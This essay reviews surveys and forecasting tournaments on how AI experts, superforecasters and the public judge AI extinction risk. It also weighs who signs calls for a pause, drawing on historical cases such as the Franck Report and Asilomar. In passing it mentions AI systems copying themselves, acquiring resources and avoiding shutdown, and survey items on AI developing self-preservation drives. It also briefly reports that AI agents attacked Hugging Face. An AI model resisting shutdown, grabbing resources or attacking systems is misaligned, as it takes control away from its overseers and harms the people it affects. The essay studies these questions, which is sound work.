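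Individual forecasters' estimates differed far more than the group medians did. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI specialists who answered gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, so you can't infer much about someone's estimate from knowing that they are an AI specialist.

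The experts also had unusually close ties to the community where the extinction argument developed. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These ties may explain some of the gap between the two groups' views, but they don't show who is right, because people who already feared AI may have gone to the meetups to meet others who did.

### What debate changed

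At the start of the tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had more than halved, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion had little net effect. News during those months may have reassured the specialists more than the superforecasters' arguments did.

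Some of the debates made no progress because the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence. In Karger's example, an expert would rely on the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion. Some participants complained afterwards that their teammates had made little effort, and that a few had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

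The tournament also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time. The people who did this best were much less worried about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to weigh scientific progress against its dangers, reports that superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others' answers put extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people with low estimates plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best.

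A less flattering explanation is that everybody assumes other people think roughly as they do. In a group with a median of 1%, a person who says 1% would then predict the group's answers well and a person who says 40% would predict them badly, whatever either of them knows about AI. Strong believers in AI risk did overestimate how worried the others were, but that is only weak evidence that they were wrong about the risk itself.

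The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the source of the disagreement in a smaller project with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. (Karger gave 25% and 0.1% in the interview.) The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Their estimates hardly changed, although Karger thinks they largely understood one another by the end.

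They also did not expect events to settle the matter soon. The institute asked how they would change their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. On average, learning the answer to the most informative of these questions would narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point. One of the questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Asking them again would be useful now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, even though that attack was not the event in the question.

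Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible collapse within the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Someone who expects the danger to come in the 2300s can take it seriously and still see no reason for a pause in 2026.

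Experts and superforecasters in the full tournament also agreed on priorities. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. They did so even though their estimates of the risk differed eightfold, perhaps because both thought AI risk was neglected.

### Whose forecasts came true

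The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's short-range forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On three tests of AI models and one mathematics competition, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

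This is a weaker reason to trust the specialists about extinction than it seems, because experts also expected rapid progress in green technology and were wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, and AI happened to meet their expectations. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the questions that could be scored.

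The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A good record of forecasting benchmarks and hydrogen prices therefore gives little guidance on whose extinction estimate to believe.

Underestimating AI's progress cannot explain most of the gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction risk. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts, of whom only about 20 answered, went from 2% to 6%, so their estimate was still six times as high. The gap must come mostly from what people think powerful AI would do, or how well they think humanity would cope.

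### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are old. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 10% figure above. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights the public group's answers to resemble the US population.

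The table's figures on harm come from the panel's May and June 2026 round. The other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the April and May round.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
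| Median chance that an AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Mean expected impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts or superforecasters, yet thinks a serious AI accident or attack is only about half as likely as they do. A simple explanation is that the public expects AI to be less powerful, and so to have smaller effects of every kind. Its doubts are more about daily life. For instance, 39% of the public expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions and 36.9% expected an improvement, compared with 58.3% of experts who expected an improvement. About two-thirds of both the public and the experts thought people would get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half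 of superforecasters.

Superforecasters are now both the most hopeful group and the one that thinks a serious incident most likely. The threshold for a serious incident, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is far below extinction, so their answer is consistent with their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk, but it does show that they don't think AI is harmless.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while experts gave 9%. In 2026, both groups on the panel gave an 80% chance that such AI, by a demanding definition, would exist before 2100. If it did arrive, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The panel's experts come from more fields than the tournament's AI specialists,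 which could explain part of the change. But superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about twice as much as the experts did.

It is unknown whether superforecasters have also become more worried about catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute published catastrophe estimates from the 2026 round only for experts. The experts' estimates, quoted at the start, were 2% by 2100 with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The superforecasters' most recent group estimate of extinction risk is therefore still from 2022, when they also put the odds of an AI gold medal in mathematics by 2025 at 40 to 1 against.

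The wording of the panel's questions has also caused problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but reported the answers as the probability of each. These figures can be very different. If every panellist thinks slow progress is 60% likely, and it then clearly happens, 100% of them will choose it. The critic also thought that the "slow" scenario already described something close to general intelligence, which left people who expect less from AI without a suitable option.

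The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, according to the comments on the post. The mistake doesn't affect the estimates of risk *within* each scenario. But combining the 2% and the 10% into one figure, as in the example of the single expert, requires the probability of each scenario, which the original question did not measure.

In the same round, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is the closest the panel came to a question about a pause, but it concerns what governments will do, so a panellist who opposed such a restriction could still predict it.

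### Pew and Elon University

The Pew Research Center asked more directly about attitudes in a comparison published in April 2025. In the second half of 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts through AI conference programmes, and they do not represent the whole field.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In contrast, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

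In 2026, the institute's panel answered nearly the same question about the next 20 years. Its experts were almost exactly as hopeful as Pew's, at 57.5%, but 42% of its public were hopeful, compared with 17% of Pew's. The passage of time is unlikely to explain this gap, since Gallup found Americans becoming less favourable towards AI in 2026. More probably, people who volunteer for a long series of forecasting surveys like technology more than most people do, and weighting by age or education doesn't remove that difference. The institute's public may therefore be too optimistic to represent Americans in general, and Pew's figure is the better one.

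Imagining the Digital Future, a centre at Elon University in North Carolina, compared a national survey of the public with a canvass of technology experts that it describes as non-scientific. Both groups named privacy as the area where AI would do most harm by 2040. The public was again more worried than the experts about jobs (55% to 43%), but the experts were more likely to expect AI to worsen wealth inequality (70% to 37%). The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because the experts were self-selected.

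AI experts were more hopeful than the public in both Pew's survey and the institute's panel, and the public was more worried about jobs in both Pew's and Elon's results, so both differences are fairly safe conclusions. AI specialists and superforecasters differed widely over extinction, even after months of debate, but the evidence comes from one 2022 tournament with about 30 AI specialists. The later project can't confirm that difference, because the institute picked people who disagreed. Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but that no longer seems to be true. The tournament doesn't settle whether the public fears extinction more or less than AI specialists do, because the public's 2% is close to the specialists' 3%, and the experiment with odds shows that the 2% could just as well have been almost zero.

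Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The large gap between experts and the public disappeared on this question: 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that regulation would not go far enough. Many of these experts must expect AI to benefit the country and still want stricter rules for it. Pew did not ask either group whether development should slow down or pause, and neither the tournament nor the two rounds of the panel asked people whether they wanted a pause.

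## Whether knowing more about AI raises or lowers concern

Knowing more about AI does not always go with less concern. Pew's experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought extinction about eight times as likely as superforecasters did.

"Expertise" can mean at least four things in this debate: technical training, daily use of AI, familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, and experience governing dangerous technologies. Few people have all four. For example, a programmer may have read nothing about AI safety, and a retired weapons inspector who knows how treaties fail may never have used a chatbot.

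### Technical training

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Of those with experience of computer science or programming, 58% supported developing AI, compared with 31% of everyone else. The difference remained after they controlled for income, education, sex and age. They also asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage 13 problems, from data privacy to AI failures that kill a tenth of humanity. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering rated all 13 as less important than other people did.

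These graduates also thought it a little less likely that machines would outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2068. Their median estimate was 73%, compared with 88% for everyone else. That might explain why they worried less about distant disasters, but not why they worried less about data privacy, which was already a problem in 2018.

Among college graduates, 57% favored AI, compared with 29% of people who had not gone beyond high school. But when Zhang and Dafoe compared people who favored AI equally, the graduates were more opposed to building machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

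Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt that technical people in general are still less concerned about AI. In Loakman and Lin's 2025 survey, 83% of the public and 46% of AI practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society. About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest. If that is right, people who work on AI feel better about it than the public does, but other technology workers do not. However, that 30% is only about 60 people from a convenience sample, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

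Even among practitioners, 51% expected AI to harm society in the future, slightly more than the share who thought it was already doing so.

### Daily use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides American adults by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users are those who had used it many times or almost every day. The first three rows come from June and July 2026, and the last two from February and March.

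| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI | 26% | 27% | 31% |

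Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but they were just as likely to expect it to harm privacy, and most wanted more regulation. Worry about jobs is best compared among people with work, because 43% of non-users were not working, compared with 26% of heavy users. Among those with work, about 46% of non-users and 42% of heavy users were worried about jobs, a difference too small to be meaningful. Heavy users seem to differ from non-users mainly in how much good they expect from AI.

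People can be both hopeful and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. A pollster who asks only whether AI will do more good than harm will find that users are more positive than non-users, and may wrongly conclude that users see less danger.

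In other surveys, too, AI users are more positive overall. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 71% of people who used generative AI daily called AI just another advancement that humans will learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup has since found that, among daily users, those who use AI once a day feel very differently about it from those who use it many times a day.

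Some people who use AI worry more about particular harms than non-users do. *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that 73% of dermatologists who used AI were concerned about patients misdiagnosing themselves with it or becoming anxious, compared with 54% of those who didn't use it. The two groups were about equally concerned about errors by the AI itself. Perhaps the users had seen how convincing a wrong answer can look to a patient. But they were also more worried about doctors who aren't dermatologists using AI, which specialists have professional reasons to dislike whether or not it is dangerous.

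The pattern reverses across countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This is compatible with the American results, because users may be calmer than non-users in every country while something else about rich countries makes everybody there more worried.

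### Acquaintance with the arguments

Severin Field tested AI experts on the vocabulary of AI safety in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that funded the survey. Of the 111 people who took part, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge programme.

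Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But some experts held beliefs from both clusters: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

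One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Of the experts, 21% said they knew the term well or a fair amount, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The ten or so safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. They know the terms from their work, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57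 for people in industry. The paper doesn't report the correlation without them.

Knowing the name of an argument is also a poor measure of whether someone accepts it. Although most of the experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Academics and people in industry scored only slightly lower on this than safety researchers. The groups disagreed much more about whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Teaching sceptics about self-preservation may therefore change little if they are unconcerned mainly because they believe we can turn the AI off.

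The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Technical training seems to go with less concern here, and familiarity with the safety arguments with more, but again the ten safety researchers could account for much of the pattern.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings did not become significantly more worried than those who read the article. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Some had probably also seen the arguments before.

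### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after they heard the case for extinction risk, though most of them had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about it. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them can be matched across the two surveys, which were identical.

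The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but it added the assumption that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

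Hearing the arguments for an hour therefore seems to increase concern among newcomers, at least for that evening. But there was no control group, the speaker was one of the study's two authors, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may give the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. The experts' views may have stayed the same because they already knew the arguments, or because they found the counterarguments more convincing than the newcomers did.

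Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. Familiarity with the arguments could still make a lasting difference, because the audience selected itself. If people came either because they knew the subject or because they were frightened, the less informed attendees would be unusually frightened, which could hide a real tendency for people who know more to be more afraid.

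Of the 89, 93% agreed before the talk with the Center for AI Safety's sentence making extinction risk a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with two earlier surveys, in which 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Someone who assumes that Harvard students know more than the average voter might conclude that knowledge lowers concern. However, nobody measured what either group knew, and the students were much younger than most voters. People with less education also tend to agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The audience at the talk is a warning against reading much into the 40%, since it gathered at the same university and agreed more than twice as often. (Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.)

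### Experience of governing

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who have run nuclear safety agencies, inspected weapons or regulated dangerous pathogens to see how that experience affects their view of AI. Some of the security officials in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey must have done such work, but the institute did not report their answers separately.

Local politicians are the closest substitute, though a weak one. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Over the same period, the share of the wider public who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%, according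 to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. The officials probably changed their minds for the same reasons as the public, and 52% of them said they were not informed enough to make decisions about AI.

Experience governing a dangerous technology could lower or raise a person's concern about AI. A former weapons inspector who caught a government cheating may think AI can be controlled too, while an officer who lived through a false missile alarm may think humanity survived nuclear weapons by luck and worry more about AI.

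### Learning, sorting and self-interest

Learning about AI might lower concern by correcting exaggerated fears, or raise it by revealing real dangers. Surveys could find either pattern even if learning changed nobody's mind, because worried people may avoid AI or choose to study its dangers. People's careers or financial interests may also influence what they believe.

Suppose a pollster finds 30 worried people among 100 AI users and 55 among 100 non-users. Perhaps all 200 were once as worried as the non-users, which would make 110 worried people, and using AI reassured 25 of the users. Or perhaps 85 were worried from the beginning, and most of them avoided AI. A single poll can't distinguish these explanations, but an earlier poll of the same people, taken before any of them used AI, could. It would have found 110 worried people under the first explanation and 85 under the second.

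Concern has not fallen as use has grown. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans interacting with AI at least several times a day rose from 22% in February 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. This is only weak evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people. Even if use explained the whole 25-point gap in concern between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey, a nine-point rise in frequent use would lower national concern by only about two points, which a poll could miss.

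There is better evidence that worried people avoid AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) finds frequent use among 11% of people who name the loss of human agency as a risk of AI, and among 26% of those who are optimistic about its effects on society. Using AI could still be what reassures people, but some non-users give concerns as their reason. In a Gallup poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (2026), about four in ten workers who had AI tools at work and didn't use them cited ethical opposition, worries about privacy or doubts that AI could help. About a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, so experience can also discourage use.

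The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two survey waves may also reflect sorting, with some critics of AI giving up its use. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share who were negative about AI's effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while overall opinion hardly changed. Critics leaving the user group would fit this pattern, but the groups are small enough that the shifts in opinion could be due to chance.

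Sorting probably works in the opposite direction for people who know the safety arguments. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence or apply for an AI safety fellowship, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. The results for newcomers at Harvard suggest that the arguments also persuade some people who hadn't encountered them before. Both effects can occur together, and none of these surveys shows which is larger.

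Self-interest may explain some of the results. Loakman and Lin point out that AI jobs are often very well paid, and the technology workers in their survey, who don't have those jobs, were no more positive than the rest of the public. But the same result would appear if only people who work on AI understood it well enough to stop worrying. Safety researchers have an interest too, since fewer people would fund their work if the danger turned out to be imaginary. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the group most inclined to reject the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time. This is some evidence against the idea that employers determine their workers' views, but the group had only about 18 people.

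Following the same people over time can help show whether learning about AI changes their concern or whether their concern affects how much they learn. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their positive and negative feelings about AI both faded while they reported growing more dependent on it, so they didn't become clearly more reassured or more alarmed. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether using AI caused these changes. The Annenberg panel, which interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, could provide one. Its researchers could check whether people who start using AI become less worried than similar people who don't, and whether worried people are more likely to stop using it. They have not published that comparison.

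A lottery would be better still. The organisers of the next talk like the one at Harvard could invite twice as many people as the hall holds, draw lots for the seats, and survey winners and losers on the day and six months later. The same method would work for free AI subscriptions or a course in machine learning. Researchers cannot assign careers by lot, so to test for self-interest they would have to survey students before they choose a field and again after some have joined AI companies, some safety institutes and some neither.

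## Whether it matters who the advocates are

If a list of signers includes no bishops, that could be evidence that the danger is exaggerated, that the signers have overlooked something a bishop would notice, or that they will lose in Congress. Critics often confuse these claims, but a campaign can overlook something and lose in Congress and still be right about the danger.

### From who signed to whether they are right

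Anyone who treats the advocates' professions as evidence about AI itself needs an argument roughly like this:

1. The people who call for a pause come from a few neighbouring fields.
2. If the danger were real, people trained in war, diplomacy, history or religion would see it too.
3. They don't see it.
4. So the danger is probably exaggerated.

Cowen did not make this argument. He concluded from the 2023 list that the signers should learn to handle more kinds of argument, advice that could apply even if they are right. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) relays a summary of his position, which is that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom to guard against an uncertain risk.

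He thinks the danger is exaggerated. The title of Book Haven's *I've never been convinced that AI will rise up* quotes him. In a column for the Star Tribune, he wrote that he thinks decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived great technological upheavals before, and that intelligence matters less in human affairs than AI's critics suppose. These reasons don't depend on who signed anything. He added that intellectuals can too easily talk themselves into expecting doom, which comes closer to judging a claim by the people who make it.

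The first premise was roughly true of the best-known signers in 2023, though with exceptions, and false of those in 2025. Faithwire's *Doomsday Clock Ticks* (2023) quotes a faith leader named Moore, apparently the Johnnie Moore who signed the 2025 statement, as saying "I think we ought to pause". The article appeared on 29 March, probably the day before Cowen asked where the clergy were.

The third premise is partly false. Most of the security officials surveyed in 2026 saw a real chance of losing control of AI, but only a small chance of mass deaths. Religious leaders have also spoken about AI. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical presents the future of AI as a choice between two building projects, one of them the Tower of Babel, according to an opinion piece excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Will the Pope Apologize to AI?* (2026). Cowen noted the change himself in an essay excerpted in TaxProf Blog's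 *Can AI Help Us Find God?*, writing that the Pope had warned that AI could deaden people's emotional lives, while the Mormon church had embraced it as a tool for religious learning.

However, a deadened emotional life is far less severe than extinction. Someone defending the inference could argue instead that people outside technology see many problems with AI but don't think it will end the world. This argument is better than the original, and it depends even more on the second premise.

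How much silence should count depends on how likely people were to speak up. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious danger at 10% before looking at any list. She thinks that historians would speak up with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. When they say nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 1%. But if she thinks they would speak up with a probability of only 20% even if the danger were real, their silence hardly matters:

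(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 9%

In March 2023 the lower figure was surely closer to the truth. GPT-4 had been out for about two weeks, few historians had reason to read about AI safety, and the organisers had approached mainly researchers and people in the industry. By 2026 silence would mean more, because everybody had heard of the subject, but many outsiders had spoken by then.

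### Whether closeness helps

Technologists might also see a danger before anyone else does. Aschenbrenner argued this in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* in April 2023, before he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He wrote that Cowen doubted anyone could forecast AI progress, but that the people who had forecast it correctly were now the ones worried about controlling AI. His examples included several builders of GPT-3, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety.

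Aschenbrenner's list leaves out AI builders who weren't worried. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, opposed the pause and complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that the doomsayers had out-argued the optimists. A good record of predicting what AI can do also doesn't show that someone can predict disasters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with estimates of extinction risk.

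A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* drew an analogy to nuclear power, pointing out that engineers can tell a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century. But reactor engineers have a tested theory of how reactors fail, and nobody has such a theory for superintelligence.

Cowen replied in the Star Tribune that AI experts are not the experts on AI's wider effects. He asked who today could model how a large number of different AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do, and thought this would take political science as well as computer science. The case for extinction does require showing both that a powerful AI system might stop obeying its operators and that nobody, including other AI systems, could contain it. A machine learning researcher has special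 knowledge of the first question but much less of the second. A military officer or a historian of failed coups might know more about the second, if they took the first seriously enough to think about it.

Even on the first question, building large models may teach people less than they think. Yudkowsky challenged engineers to name one fact relevant to alignment that a person could learn only by building systems at scale. *AI #6* reports that he got 23 replies and only one came close to a concrete insight. Alyssa Vance, who sent that reply, agreed that she could have read it in a paper. This counters the charge that Yudkowsky hasn't built enough to judge. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to people who have built large models, since outsiders can assess a danger that anyone can learn about by reading.

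Cowen's argument about missing papers is stronger than the one about missing clergy. In April 2023 he looked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from artificial general intelligence is high and, as he told readers of Marginal Revolution, found none. He thought that if the chance of disaster were even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. Missing papers are better evidence than missing professions because people who believed in the risk had every reason to write them. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied that his field had been remiss and that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted that a formal model would be very informative, and he aimed instead to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis worth investigating. Economists expect a model because they use models to settle questions, but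 a model of a machine that doesn't exist yet would give results that depend almost entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

### Physicists in 1945 and biologists in 1974

Scientists have asked for restraint in their own fields before, in groups far narrower than the signers of the pause letter.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, sent a report to the secretary of war. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, whose other members were physicists, chemists and a doctor. The Franck Report urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. The committee argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and wreck the trust needed for international control.

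The US government instead followed the advice of four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, and bombed Hiroshima in August. The four could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and they added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Cowen makes a very similar point about AI experts.

Franck's committee was right about the arms race. It expected that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need perhaps 20 years. The scientists foresaw this political consequence better than the general did, partly because they knew how little of the physics was secret.

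Hardly any diplomats or historians had heard of the bomb, so none joined the scientists, who called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". Some outsiders who did know shared their unease. Ralph Bard, a financier serving as under secretary of the navy, learned of the bomb through his job and urged the government to warn Japan before using it.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Franck's committee wanted to restrain the use of a weapon, while a pause would stop people from building something. The committee also had only one government to persuade. Outsiders were silent in 1945 because the weapon was secret, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT in 2023.

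The biologists' case is closer to a pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method the year before. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

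In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should come next. Nearly all were biologists, but a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also attended. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the hazard, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the experiments were much safer than people had feared.

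One group of practitioners from a narrow range of fields was right about the nuclear arms race, and another seems to have overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA. An onlooker who knew only their professions could not have told which group to believe. Two famous cases can't show how often practitioners are right.

The biologists had a much easier task than anyone who wants to pause AI. They could describe the experiments they wanted to stop, relatively few laboratories could do them, and much of the American work relied on public grants that the government could withdraw. Hardly any money depended on working fast, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976, after the halt had ended. Most of the biologists also didn't think they were in a race with a hostile state, though the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the same methods.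 In AI, rivals would already be watching each other when a pause began.

### Who gains from a warning

Many critics suspect that technologists warn about AI because they benefit from the warnings. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reports that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the pause letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought talk of doom makes AI companies look more powerful than they are. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), published one day after the letter, lists hype first among the criticisms.

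In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis suspected a competitive motive. GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model at the time, so a halt on training anything stronger would mainly have held back OpenAI while other companies caught up. Many of those companies were listed as signers' employers. Platformer adds that Musk, who had his own AI ambitions, was the main funder of the institute behind the letter. Leading companies might also want rules that they can afford and start-ups can't. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models.

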